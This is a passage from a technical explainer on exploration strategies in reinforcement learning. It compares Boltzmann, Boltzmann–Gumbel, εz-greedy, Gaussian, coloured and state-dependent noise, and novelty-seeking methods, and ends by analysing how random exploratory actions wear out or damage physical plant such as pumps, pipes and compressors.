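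This schedule also makes little use of the estimated values while exploring. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 1, no action can be more than 2.7 times as likely as another, so the agent explores almost uniformly in the first phase. It then becomes almost greedy. In a run of a million rounds with two actions whose mean rewards differ by 0.1, the first phase lasts about 120,000 rounds. If the difference were 0.01, the first phase would last longer than the run itself. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues conclude that the standard rule is no better than epsilon-greedy at keeping regret low.

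### Matching the noise to the number of trials

An agent can follow the Boltzmann rule by adding a random number τZ to each action's estimate and taking the action with the highest total. If each Z is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right, this procedure gives exactly the Boltzmann probabilities. The rule's weakness is that every action gets noise of the same scale, however many times the agent has tried it.

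Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues therefore give each action its own scale. Their rule, Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, takes the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + C Z(a)/√N(a)

where N(a) is the number of trials of action a and C is a constant. The noise shrinks at the same rate as the typical error of an average. If one pump speed has 500 trials behind it and another has 2, the noise on the second is about 16 times as large, so the second speed gets many more chances to improve on its estimate. In the two-action example, an action that failed once keeps its large noise until the agent tries it again, so the agent eventually returns to it.

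The rule does not require knowing the gap or the length of the run. When all the gaps are at least Δ, its regret is at most of order K(ln T)²/Δ, slightly worse than the order K(ln T)/Δ of the upper confidence bound rule UCB1. Its regret is also at most of order √(KT) ln K for any gaps, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found a problem showing that this rule cannot avoid the factor ln K.

The designer still has to choose C, which should match the noise in the rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, the recommended value is 0.5. If C is too small, the guarantee still holds, but one of its terms grows exponentially with the square of the factor by which C is too small. At a quarter of the right value, that term contains a factor of about 3,000. The rule's probabilities also no longer have a simple formula, which makes it harder to evaluate other policies from its records.

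Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues simulated a million rounds of choosing among ten actions. The best action gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.51, and each of the others did so with probability 0.50. Some versions of ordinary Boltzmann exploration did reasonably well with a lucky choice of parameter. In a second test, the researchers set the best action's first 5,000 rewards to 0. Every ordinary version then failed to find the best action, while Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration and an upper confidence bound rule continued to perform well. Chance would practically never produce 5,000 zeros in a row, so the second test measures recovery from an extreme start, such as a faulty sensor might cause, rather than typical performance.

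Gupta, Kong and colleagues (2019) propose a simpler method in *Almost Boltzmann Exploration*. In cycle i, the agent tries every action c·i^α times, rounded down, and then follows the ordinary Boltzmann rule for K × 2^i steps, with β growing in proportion to √t. The forced trials retest every action, even one the agent has estimated to be poor. Because the Boltzmann phase doubles in length each cycle, the forced trials take up a shrinking share of the run, and regret grows as K(ln T)^(1+α). A small α brings this close to the ideal logarithmic rate.

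However, the guarantee applies only to extremely long runs, because the bound on regret also contains a constant that grows exponentially as the gaps shrink. With c = α = 1 and a gap of 0.5, which is a very easy problem, that constant is more than 10⁵³. Lowering α improves the growth rate but makes the constant even larger.

Gupta and colleagues also tested the method on choosing components for image classifiers and on simulated recommendations in social networks, where it did as well as or better than the other methods. But in several of these tests they set c = 0.1 and α = 0.7. With those values, the number of forced trials in the printed algorithm rounds down to zero until cycle 27, which begins after more than 134 million steps per action. If the software followed the printed version, the agent probably never made a forced trial, and the good results came from ordinary Boltzmann exploration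 with rapid cooling. That would fit the theory, in which rapid cooling usually works well but occasionally fails completely.

### Many actions, and many states

The failures above all involve few actions. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, show that Boltzmann exploration with one shared, falling temperature can do nearly as well as any rule when many actions are close to the best. Getting stuck then loses little reward, as with greedy learning, and when the rule doesn't draw the best action, it usually draws another good one.

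Their simulations drew the mean rewards uniformly between 0 and 1. With 20 actions and 50,000 rounds, the greedy rule had an average regret of 1,056, Boltzmann exploration 604 and Thompson sampling 102. With 400 actions and 5,000 rounds, Boltzmann exploration had slightly lower regret than Thompson sampling, 398 against 444. About half of the 398 came from trying every action once at the start.

Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026) proved the first regret bound for ordinary Q-learning with Boltzmann exploration in problems with many states, in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*. Their bound depends heavily on the smallest gap in any state between the value of the best action and that of another action. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount rate of 0.9 and a smallest gap of 0.1, the bound grows roughly as N^0.9994 for N steps.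 A run 1,000 times as long would therefore lower the guaranteed limit on average loss per step by less than half a per cent.

Mixing in uniform random draws removes this dependence on the gap. The same paper analyses an agent that picks actions uniformly at random with a slowly falling probability ε and otherwise follows a Boltzmann rule with a falling temperature. Its regret grows at most as about N^0.9, so a run 1,000 times as long halves the upper bound on average loss. Methods that add an uncertainty bonus have much better bounds, of order √N. Actual losses may be much smaller than any of these bounds.

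### An average that can mislead the learner

Boltzmann exploration can also interfere with how an on-policy agent learns its action values. SARSA's target includes the value of the next action the agent takes. If the agent draws that action by the Boltzmann rule, its expected value is the Boltzmann average

boltz(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ xᵢ exp(βxᵢ) / Σ exp(βxᵢ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the action values in the next state.

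The usual convergence argument requires the average to be a non-expansion, meaning that its output never changes by more than the largest change in any input. Discounting then shrinks any error at each update. The maximum, the ordinary mean and the epsilon-greedy mixture of the two are non-expansions, but the Boltzmann average is not. At β = 1, the average of 2 and 0 is 1.76, and the average of 3 and 0 is 2.86, so raising one input by 1 raises the output by 1.10. This happens because the change increases the best value and also makes the agent more likely to choose it. A discount rate of 0.98 reduces the change only to 1.07, so the error still grows.

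*An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2017) gives a small example in which Boltzmann exploration prevents SARSA from settling. It has two states and two actions, with γ = 0.98, α = 0.1 and β = 16.55. The agent takes highly rated actions more often, which helps keep their ratings high, and low ratings persist in the same way. The example therefore has two fixed points, meaning two sets of action values that the expected update leaves unchanged, and random variation keeps moving the agent's estimates between them.

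To repair this, they propose a different average, called mellowmax:

mm(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/ω) ln( (1/n) Σ exp(ωxᵢ) )

The parameter ω plays a role similar to β. As ω grows, mellowmax approaches the maximum, and as ω approaches zero, it approaches the ordinary mean. Mellowmax is always a non-expansion. If no input rises by more than d, each exponential grows by a factor of at most exp(ωd), and so does their mean. After taking the logarithm and dividing by ω, mellowmax therefore rises by at most d. For example, with ω = 1 and inputs of 2 and 0, raising the first input to 3 raises mellowmax by 0.92.

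Mellowmax produces a number but doesn't specify how to choose actions. Asadi and Littman therefore look for the most random action probabilities whose average value equals mellowmax. The result is a Boltzmann rule with its own temperature in each state. For values of 2 and 0 and ω = 1, the temperature is about 2.2. The agent finds the temperature by solving an equation numerically whenever it needs to act. This rule gives SARSA a single fixed point, but the temperature still ignores how often the agent has tried each action, so the regret problem remains.

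The instability seems uncommon. In 200 randomly generated decision problems, Asadi and Littman found that repeated updates with the Boltzmann average failed to settle within 1,000 iterations in 8 cases and had more than one fixed point in 3. Mellowmax had neither problem. They also tested SARSA on a simulated taxi that earns far more for delivering three passengers than for one or two. With epsilon-greedy exploration, the agent rarely delivered all three. Boltzmann exploration earned much more reward, about as much as the mellowmax version.

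Even when the Boltzmann average keeps the action values from converging, they may stay close enough to the optimal values to be useful. Song, Parr and Carin (2019), in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, proved a limit on how far the average can push them from optimal. They then replaced the maximum with the Boltzmann average in the update of a deep Q-network, but still chose actions with epsilon-greedy. Average scores rose on all six Atari games they tried, for example from 4,090 to 8,067 on *Seaquest*. They attribute the improvement to averaging reducing the error that arises because the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Mellowmax did about as well, but only with a fixed parameter, because solving the equation for the parameter in each state was too slow in these games.

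### From estimated values to learned preferences

The exponential formula also works with numbers that are not estimates of reward. In the gradient bandit algorithm, the agent keeps a preference for each action and draws actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the preferences. After a positive reward, it raises the preference for the action it took and lowers the others. Preferences can keep moving apart until the agent is nearly greedy. Value estimates level off as they become accurate, so the designer has to lower the temperature by hand to get the same effect. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that the gradient bandit algorithm converges to the best action even with a constant learning rate, provided that no two actions have the same mean reward. No action's probability can shrink faster than about 1/t, where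 t is the number of steps, so the agent never stops trying any action. The speed of convergence depends on the problem and the starting preferences.

Language models generate text with the same formula. At each step the network gives every token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit, and the program samples a token with probability proportional to exp(logit/τ). Logits, like preferences, do not estimate reward. When developers train a model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, often collapses, and the model keeps producing nearly the same solutions. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the update. Rewarding a token that is already likely narrows the distribution, and a model that is already good at a task earns most of its rewards from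 likely tokens. Sampling at a higher temperature during training can help. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that a temperature of 0.6 left too little exploration, and *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that training was more stable at 1.2. But more entropy does not reliably mean better results. Petrenko and colleagues found higher accuracy in runs that kept more entropy throughout, whereas *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found no consistent relation across several training methods. With one method, entropy fell almost to zero early in training, yet the model still solved 71% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 77% for the model trained with the best method.

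## Exploration over many steps and with continuous controls

Epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration both make a fresh random choice at every step, which works badly when a better plan needs several unusual actions in a row. With K actions to choose from, an epsilon-greedy agent takes any particular exploratory action with probability ε/K. It therefore carries out a particular sequence of H exploratory actions with probability

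(ε/K)^H

With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the probability of taking five particular non-greedy actions in a row is 0.025⁵, or about one in 100 million. A pump controller that acts every five minutes would need nearly a thousand years, on average, to try that sequence once. Each additional non-greedy action in the sequence makes the wait 40 times as long. Setting ε to 1 raises the probability to one in 1,024, but then the agent never uses what it has learned.

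Suppose the cheapest way to supply the town is to run the pump at high speed for an hour before the evening and then switch it off. A single five-minute burst uses extra electricity and barely raises the tank level before the agent returns to its usual speed. Each burst therefore looks like a mistake, and the agent practically never tries the full hour.

Independent random moves also tend to cancel out. After 100 random steps up or down, an agent is typically only about 10 steps from where it started. In *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) simulated an agent that walks straight down an open grid when it follows its greedy policy. With ε at 0.5 or below, the agent almost never left a narrow band around that path.

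### When simple exploration is enough

Even so, agents with simple exploration have learned to play many video games well. In *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) worked out which problems allow this. Their agent acts in episodes of H steps. Before each episode, it refits its action values to all the data it has collected. During the episode, it follows the greedy policy with some random exploration.

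They measure the difficulty of a problem by its myopic exploration gap. Suppose the agent's current greedy policy is not the best one. To discover this, the agent doesn't have to find the best policy, only a better one that its random actions reach often enough. The gap is the improvement that such a policy offers, reduced according to how rarely exploration visits the states and actions that the policy would use. For a greedy policy π,

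α(π) = max (V(π′) − V(π)) / √c

where V is a policy's expected return and the maximum runs over all other policies π′ and all numbers c ≥ 1. The choice of c has to satisfy a condition: at every step, the exploring agent must reach each state and action at least 1/c times as often as π′ would, and at least 1/c times as often as π would. (This α has nothing to do with the learning rate.)

Take an episode of five steps in which actions have predictable effects, and suppose the only better policy earns 0.2 more. With ε = 0.1 and four actions:

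- If the better policy differs only in its last action, the exploring agent follows it with probability 0.925⁴ × 0.025, so c is about 55 and 1/α² is about 1,400.
- If it differs in all five actions, c is about 100 million and 1/α² is about 2.6 billion.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the agent still uses a poor greedy policy in at most about H²d/α² episodes, where d measures the complexity of the problem. For a table of action values, d is at most about the number of entries. Dann and colleagues also constructed problems in which epsilon-greedy needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/α², so a better proof could not remove the dependence on 1/α².

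In the worst case, α is (ε/K)^(H/2) times the greedy policy's shortfall, and the number of episodes grows as (K/ε)^H. Boltzmann exploration has a similar worst case, with exp(−1/τ) in place of ε when action values lie between 0 and 1.

Simple exploration succeeds under two kinds of conditions. In the first, actions have little influence on the next state. If they have none, α is at least √(ε/K) times the shortfall, however long the episode is. A recommendation system whose suggestions don't affect which user arrives next is close to this case, but a tank isn't, because its level depends on hours of earlier pumping.

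The other favourable condition is frequent reward along the way. Dann and colleagues give the example of a grid where the agent needs 13 correct moves to reach a goal. If only the goal gives a reward, 1/α² is about 3 × 10²¹ for ε = 0.1. If there is also a small reward every two moves, 1/α² is at most about a million, because the agent never needs to make more than two correct moves by chance to improve. But small rewards can also lead away from the goal, and an agent that has learned to collect those again needs to make all 13 correct moves by chance.

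Designers often add hints through potential-based shaping, which changes individual rewards but not the total return of any policy. Since α depends only on total returns, shaping cannot improve epsilon-greedy exploration. Dann and colleagues attribute its practical success to its effect on initial action values.

The same analysis bounds regret over T episodes. If α shrinks as (ε/K)^(h/2), where h is roughly the number of exploratory actions the agent needs in a row, regret grows at most as T^((h+1)/(h+2)) with the best constant ε. For h = 1 this is T^(2/3), the same order as for a bandit. For h = 5, running 1,000 times as many episodes lowers the bound on average regret per episode by a factor of only 2.7, compared with 10 for a bandit.

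### Repeating a random action

Dabney and colleagues change epsilon-greedy in one respect: the agent repeats each random action for a random number of steps. Their rule, εz-greedy (pronounced "easy-greedy"), works as follows:

1. With probability 1 − ε, the agent takes the greedy action for one step and then chooses again.
2. Otherwise it picks an action uniformly at random and draws a duration n.
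3. It repeats that action for n steps, whatever states it passes through, and then returns to step 1.

The probability that a random action lasts n steps is proportional to 1/n². About 61% of random actions therefore last a single step, 13% last at least five and 0.6% last at least 100. Biologists have used similar distributions to describe how animals search for food, with many short moves and a few very long ones. Dabney and colleagues also tried uniform and exponential distributions on a chain of states where the rewards grow larger further along. The heavy-tailed 1/n² distribution did best, because with short durations the agent never reached the distant rewards, and with uniformly long ones it had too little time to use what it had learned.

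With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the probability of starting a run of one particular action lasting at least five steps is now about one in 300, up from one in 100 million. This helps only with repetition. A sequence that alternates between two actions becomes about seven times less likely, because nearly every draw in it must last exactly one step.

The same ε also produces far more exploration than before. Dabney and colleagues capped most durations at 10,000 steps, which gives an average of about six. At ε = 0.1, the agent would spend about 40% of its time on random actions. To keep the old share, a designer has to lower ε to about 0.02.

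On four small problems with rare rewards, εz-greedy learned much better than epsilon-greedy. One of them, DeepSea, is a grid in which the agent moves down one row per step, chooses between two directions, and reaches the reward only by choosing the same one every time. When Dabney and colleagues scrambled the effects of the actions separately in each state, repeating an action no longer moved the agent consistently in one direction, and εz-greedy lost its advantage.

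The rule was then tested on 57 Atari games with an agent called R2D2. Scores are scaled so that a random player gets 0 and a human gets 1. The "human gap" is the average shortfall below the human score, counting any game where the agent beats humans as zero.

| Agent | Median score | Mean score | Human gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 with its usual exploration | 16.44 | 39.55 | 0.102 |
| R2D2 with εz-greedy | 17.77 | 40.16 | 0.077 |
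| R2D2 with random network distillation | 11.14 | 42.17 | 0.151 |

Random network distillation (RND) gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. RND and similar methods often beat εz-greedy on the games that are hardest to explore, but they did worse on many of the others. The εz-greedy rule closed a quarter of the gap to human performance and lost little on other games. Its benefit was smaller with a second agent, Rainbow, which had a median score of 2.26 with added epsilon-greedy exploration and 2.30 with εz-greedy. The R2D2 results are averages of three runs, each of 30 billion frames, or about 16 years of play at normal speed.

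Dabney and colleagues expect their rule to do worse than epsilon-greedy in environments where repeating an action many times is useless or fatal, such as a grid with many mines. Holding one random setting on a plant moves the equipment much further from its normal state than a single random step would.

### Gaussian noise and the entropy bonus

Pumps, valves and robot motors often accept any value within a range, so the agent has no list of actions to draw from. The usual solution is a neural network that outputs a preferred action μ(s), to which the agent adds noise:

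a = μ(s) + σz

Here z is a new draw from the standard normal distribution at every step, and σ sets the size of the noise. If the preferred pump speed is 60% and σ is 5 percentage points, the agent runs the pump between 55% and 65% about two-thirds of the time. It goes above 80% about once in 30,000 steps. Unlike epsilon-greedy, this rule changes almost every action a little and rarely tries one far from the preferred action.

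Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for robots, learns the size of the noise as well as the preferred action. It does so by adding a bonus for randomness to the objective. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, give this objective as the expected sum over time of

r + τ H(π(·|s))

where H is the entropy of the agent's action probabilities and τ sets how much entropy is worth relative to reward. In this expression H no longer stands for a number of steps.

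This bonus makes SAC the continuous relative of Boltzmann exploration. Consider one state with a finite list of actions and fixed values Q(a), and look for the probabilities p(a) that maximise

Σ p(a) Q(a) − τ Σ p(a) ln p(a)

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another must not change the objective, so Q(a) − τ ln p(a) must be the same for every action. Therefore p(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ), which is the Boltzmann rule. For two actions worth 10 and 9 with τ = 1, the rule gives the better action a probability of 73% and scores 10.31 on this objective. Always choosing the better action scores 10, and choosing evenly scores 10.19.

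With continuous actions, the ideal probability density is likewise proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), but sampling from it directly is difficult. SAC approximates it with a normal distribution squashed to fit the allowed range. If the value falls quadratically around the best action, the ideal density is itself normal, and a steeper fall makes it narrower. Suppose that moving the pump speed 10 points away from the best setting lowers the value by 1 at night and by 25 in the evening. With τ = 1, the standard deviation of the speed is about 7 points at night and 1.4 points in the evening. The agent therefore explores more widely when it estimates that speed has little effect on value.

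Current versions of SAC adjust τ automatically to hold the average entropy near a target. If the designer multiplies all rewards by 10, τ adapts, which it doesn't do in the ordinary Boltzmann rule. But entropy doesn't depend on how often the agent has tried each action, so SAC's exploration is still undirected. SAC also draws its noise independently at every step.

### Noise with a memory

In continuous control, the simplest way to stop the noise from cancelling out is to make each deviation resemble the previous one. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise does this by keeping a fraction φ of the last deviation and adding a new random part:

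x ← φx + √(1 − φ²) z

The agent then takes the action μ(s) + σx. With φ = 0.9, the deviations are as large as before, but over 100 steps they add up to about 42σ, compared with 10σ for independent noise. A tank level or a robot arm that accumulates the effect of its inputs therefore moves about four times as far. Engineers have used a related method, a random walk within fixed limits, on real fans and valves.

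Coloured noise allows finer adjustment of how quickly the noise varies. Its power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^κ, so a larger κ gives slower, smoother swings. White noise, which is independent at each step, has κ = 0, pink noise has κ = 1, and red noise, which resembles Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, has κ = 2. *Pink Noise Is All You Need* (Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that pink noise significantly outperformed both white and Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise across a wide range of simulated tasks, and recommended it as the default.

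Later experiments found a smaller benefit. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (López, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) compared several noise colours on 12 simulated tasks, using the algorithms SAC and TD3. Red and Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise did worst. Pink noise did better than white with SAC but not with TD3. Raising κ from 0.7 to 0.9 during training, a schedule based on the movements of four infants, gave the best average result. But this schedule beat white noise in only 56% of paired runs and came first in only one of the 24 combinations of task and algorithm.

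The best noise colour depends on how far the agent needs to travel. In simulated random walks inside a square, López and colleagues found that white noise kept the walker near the centre, while red noise drove it to the edges, where it stayed. They conclude that white noise would suit a smaller space and red noise a larger one.

This may explain why red noise did well in *Fade to... Red?* (López and Cruz, 2026), a study of robot arms and hands whose tasks last only 50 to 100 steps. López and Cruz first moved a simulated arm by noise alone for 50 steps at a time. The gripper's maximum distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm with white noise, 47.0 cm with pink and 61.4 cm with red. Measured by how abruptly they changed direction, the commands were 19 times as jerky with white noise as with red.

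They then trained SAC on four tasks, with 30 runs for each task and type of noise. Averaged over the tasks, red noise was 68% less jerky than white noise during training, and pink noise was 47% less jerky. SAC learned somewhat faster with either colour than with white noise, but most of this gain came from the easiest task, reaching for a point. On a block-grasping task, SAC learned significantly more slowly with 15 of the 48 coloured alternatives than with white noise, perhaps because persistent noise holds the gripper open or shut for too long. No colour gave a significantly higher success rate at the end of training.

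López and Cruz also changed the colour of the noise during training. The final colour had no measurable effect on learning. By the end of training, SAC has reduced the size of its noise, so the colour matters less for learning. But ending with red noise instead of white made exploration 40% to 51% less jerky. For a robot, the clearest benefit of correlated noise is therefore smoother motion, although López and Cruz measured this only in simulated commands.

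Correlated noise can also change which policy is best. *Pink Noise LQR* shows this for linear systems with quadratic costs, a standard model in control engineering. The best policy while the agent explores with pink noise may therefore be slightly suboptimal once the noise stops.

### Noise that depends on the state

Raffin and colleagues smooth exploration in a different way. Their method, generalized state-dependent exploration (gSDE), calculates the deviation from the state:

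a = μ(s) + W f(s)

Here f(s) is a set of features that the policy network computes, and W is a matrix of random weights. The agent draws new weights only every n steps. Between draws, the same state always produces the same deviation, and similar states usually produce similar ones, so the action changes smoothly as the robot moves. With n = 1, the noise is again independent from step to step.

They compared gSDE with other kinds of noise on four simulated walking and running tasks, using SAC for 10 runs of a million steps each. To measure smoothness, they calculated a continuity cost, which is 0 if the action never changes and 100 if it jumps from one limit to the other at every step. Averaged over the four tasks, their results are:

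| Exploration | Return | Continuity cost in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,260 | 2.1 |
| Independent Gaussian noise | 2,762 | 4.3 |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise | 2,458 | 2.3 |
| Noise on the policy's parameters | 2,527 | 2.3 |
| gSDE, new weights every 8 steps | 2,824 | 3.2 |
| gSDE, new weights every 64 steps | 2,733 | 2.8 |
| gSDE, new weights every episode | 2,639 | 2.4 |

Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise nearly halved the continuity cost but lowered the return by 11%. gSDE with new weights every 64 steps cut the continuity cost by a third and lowered the return by only about 1%.

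Raffin and colleagues also trained a real robot's flexible neck, moved by four tendons. They had to stop the run with Gaussian noise early because it was damaging the tendons. With gSDE, two hours of training gave an average position error of 2.7 mm, compared with 1.3 mm for an existing controller based on a model of the neck. The two controllers had similar orientation errors. Filtering fast changes out of the Gaussian noise gave similar accuracy to gSDE, but the resulting policy moved the neck almost twice as jerkily. They also used gSDE to train a four-legged robot to walk in about eight hours and a model car to drive around a track in under half an hour, both without a simulator.

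In the tests by López and Cruz, gSDE learned more slowly than any colour of noise and was jerkier than red noise. However, they drew new weights only once per episode, which gave the lowest return of the three settings in Raffin and colleagues' simulations, so the comparison probably understates what gSDE can do with more frequent draws.

### Exploring towards unfamiliar states

Smoother or more persistent noise carries an agent further, but still in a random direction. An agent that knows where its data are thin can head there deliberately. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, built such a method, called DEVOTE, on top of SAC. It works in three parts:

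- The agent starts with fixed random functions of states and actions and trains a network to cancel them wherever it has data. What remains is small for familiar states and actions and tends to be larger for unfamiliar ones, so it serves as a measure of novelty.
- A second network estimates how much novelty the agent can reach in future from each state and action, in the same way that an action value estimates future reward.
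- One policy maximises expected reward plus novelty and collects all the data. Another maximises expected reward and supplies the final behaviour.

The second part deals with long action sequences, which take exponentially many tries to find at random. Novelty many steps away raises the value of the first action toward it, so the agent doesn't need to choose the whole sequence by chance.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues first removed the rewards from three simulated tasks and measured how much of each the agent visited. Ordinary SAC covered little in all three. One was a 50-row version of DeepSea, where an agent choosing at random has about a one in 100 billion chance of reaching the far corner in the 10,000 episodes allowed. DEVOTE matched the best alternative in DeepSea and covered more than any other method in a spiral maze and in a task with a running robot. The other directed methods were inconsistent.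 RND improved on SAC in DeepSea and with the running robot but failed in the maze, and Thompson sampling did well only in the maze.

Two other tasks included rewards that lead the agent into a trap. In one, a simulated ant earns reward for moving towards a goal and loses reward for moving away from the goal, but a wall blocks the direct route. These rewards resemble the misleading small rewards in the grid that Dann and colleagues describe. DEVOTE earned the highest return on both tasks and reached the goal earlier than the other methods, within 40 million steps.

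These results show a clear weakness of undirected exploration, but the researchers chose the tasks because they demand a lot of exploration. They also tuned one setting of DEVOTE separately for each task, and they offer no guarantee that DEVOTE is efficient. The Atari results show that a novelty bonus can lower scores where simple exploration already works.

Undirected methods can also fail on problems that look simple. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained agents to adjust one setting of an optimization program while it ran, a problem for which mathematicians had derived a very good policy. A deep Q-network with epsilon-greedy exploration and PPO, an algorithm that samples from its own action probabilities, both explored too little as the problem grew. Adding a suitable constant to every reward made the Q-network explore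 more and perform about as well as the mathematicians' policy. A negative constant works much like high initial values. PPO remained stuck on inferior policies even after an extensive search for better PPO settings.

Directed exploration has its own risk on a physical plant, because an agent that seeks novelty plans actions that take the plant out of its usual operating range, towards conditions where the agent has the least data. An epsilon-greedy agent rarely strays far from that range.

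## How random actions damage physical equipment

An exploring agent can damage equipment without taking it far from its usual range, because sudden or frequent changes also cause harm. The survey *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists safe exploration as an open research problem. On a physical system, a bad action may destroy the agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave, and epsilon-greedy does nothing to avoid such actions.

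Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) observe in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that almost any physical system can destroy or degrade itself. A plant has no separate copy for training, so the agent has to act safely and perform reasonably well while it is still learning. The designer may not have a full list of what to forbid, because operators often take safety limits for granted without specifying them, and plant records contain so few violations that they may not show where the limits lie.

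### Wear

Motors, valves and compressors wear when they start, stop or change direction. Suppose an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 can switch a refrigeration compressor on or off once a minute, on a hot day when the compressor should run continuously. The agent keeps it off 5% of the time, or 72 minutes a day. Because each draw is independent, those minutes are spread over about 68 separate stops instead of one long one, and every restart puts a high electrical and mechanical load on the motor.

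Limiting the size of each action does not prevent random exploration from wearing out equipment. In the robot-neck experiment by Raffin and colleagues, each command could change the target force on a tendon by at most 5 newtons, and the force had to stay between 10 and 40 newtons. But the agent sent 30 commands a second, and the random noise in its actions moved the tendons back and forth so that they rubbed against their bearings. The researchers concluded that continuing the run would have broken the tendons.

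Pipes suffer from repeated changes too. *Water Hammer in Pumped Sewer Mains*, a design guide from Aalborg University, estimates that a pump stopping about once an hour makes some 500,000 stops in 50 years. Each stop sets off several pressure swings, and each swing weakens the pipe slightly. Engineers add up this fatigue with Miner's rule: if a pipe can survive N swings of a given size, each one uses up 1/N of its life. (The guide warns that nobody has thoroughly confirmed the rule for plastic pipes.)

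A controller that chooses among four pump speeds, including "off", every 30 seconds with ε = 0.1 will randomly choose "off" about three times per hour of running. A pump that normally stops once an hour would then stop about four times. If all the stops are equally abrupt, a pipe designed to withstand 50 years of hourly stops would reach its fatigue limit in about 12 years.

### Pressure surges

A single abrupt change can also do damage by itself. When a valve closes suddenly, the water next to it stops first, and the boundary between stopped and moving water travels back along the pipe at a speed a. In t seconds, it stops a column of length at and mass ρAat, where ρ is the density of water and A is the cross-sectional area of the pipe. Reducing the speed of that column by Δv takes a force of ρAaΔv. Dividing by the area gives the pressure rise, a result known as the Joukowsky equation:

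Δp = ρ a Δv

If the water has a density of 1,000 kg/m³ and a wave speed of 1,200 m/s, slowing it by 1 m/s adds 1.2 million pascals, or 12 bar, to the normal pressure in the pipe. That increase is about the pressure under 120 metres of water.

The wave speed depends on the pipe's stiffness. The Aalborg guide gives a calculated speed of 1,270 m/s for a small steel pipe. For a plastic pipe half a metre in diameter with a 15 mm wall, its formula gives about 310 m/s, so the same change in flow produces a surge of only 3 bar. But the plastic pipe is also weaker, with a pressure rating of 6 bar.

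The surge also reaches its full height only if the valve closes before the wave has travelled to the far end of the pipe and back. This takes 2L/a seconds for a pipe of length L and wave speed a, or 5 seconds for a 3 km pipe with a wave speed of 1,200 m/s. The returning wave lowers the pressure, sometimes so far that the water boils and leaves pockets of vapour. When these pockets collapse, the pressure jumps again.

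Whether a random action causes a surge therefore depends on the equipment between the agent and the water. According to the guide, a pump drive that changes speed gradually can eliminate water hammer almost entirely, except during a power failure. If the agent's command goes straight to a fast valve or switches the pump off at once, no equipment slows the change in flow.

In a test on a 3 km sewer main in western Denmark, engineers started two pumps and shut both down about a minute later. The pressure near the pumps fell slightly below atmospheric pressure, then rose to the equivalent of 75 metres of water half a minute after the shutdown. Danish practice allows a total swing of 36 metres for a plastic pipe rated at 6 bar. The operators installed an air chamber to cushion the swings. An agent that randomly chose "high" and then "off" a minute later would run and stop the pumps in the same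 way.

Pressure surges have caused serious accidents under ordinary control. Heinsbroek and Pothof's lecture slides, *CT5550 Waterhammer*, describe a 150 km pipeline that burst during commissioning tests because a control valve closed too early. *Hydraulic Transients*, a 2020 issue of the engineering magazine Hydrolink, describes a 1950 accident at the Oigawa power station in Japan, where an operator's error caused a surge that burst a supply pipe and killed three people.

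The cause of a much larger accident, at the Sayano-Shushenskaya dam in Siberia, is still in dispute. In August 2009, a turbine there suddenly lost its electrical load. Water then burst up through the unit and flooded the powerhouse, killing 75 people. The Russian safety regulator blamed metal fatigue from long vibration, which had weakened the studs that held down the turbine cover. Frank Hamill, an engineer writing in Hydrolink, argues that the gates controlling the water closed too fast, causing the water below the turbine to break apart and then slam back together. He objects that worn studs in one turbine do not explain why two others failed in the same way moments later. In March 2010, before Hamill first published his explanation, another engineer, Donald Erpenbeck, had rejected the idea that the gates closed too fast, arguing that other parts of the system should have prevented it.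 Hamill found no published record of the closing time, which would help to settle the question.

### Drift and delay

A long random action can move a plant far from its normal state. Suppose the town's tank holds an hour's supply above its lowest permitted level, and the controller acts every five minutes. An epsilon-greedy controller practically never randomly chooses "off" 12 times in a row. With εz-greedy, which repeats each random action for a random number of steps, about 5% of random actions last at least 12 steps. Even if ε is lowered to 0.02 to keep the share of random steps at about 10%, the controller would switch the pump off for an hour or more about once every two weeks.

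For most of that hour, the agent's reward would be higher than usual, because the pump uses no electricity and the pressure stays within limits. The agent is penalized only when the tank is nearly empty, and by then the pump may need hours to refill it.

In other plants, the agent can lose control of the process before it breaks any limit. For example, suppose a chemical reaction gives off 100 kW of heat at 80°C and twice as much for every 10°C above that, while the cooling system can remove at most 300 kW. Above 96°C, the reaction produces more heat than full cooling can remove, so the temperature keeps rising whatever the agent does. If the permitted maximum is 110°C, the recorded temperatures are still acceptable at that point, even though a random cut in coolant flow might have started the rise many minutes earlier.

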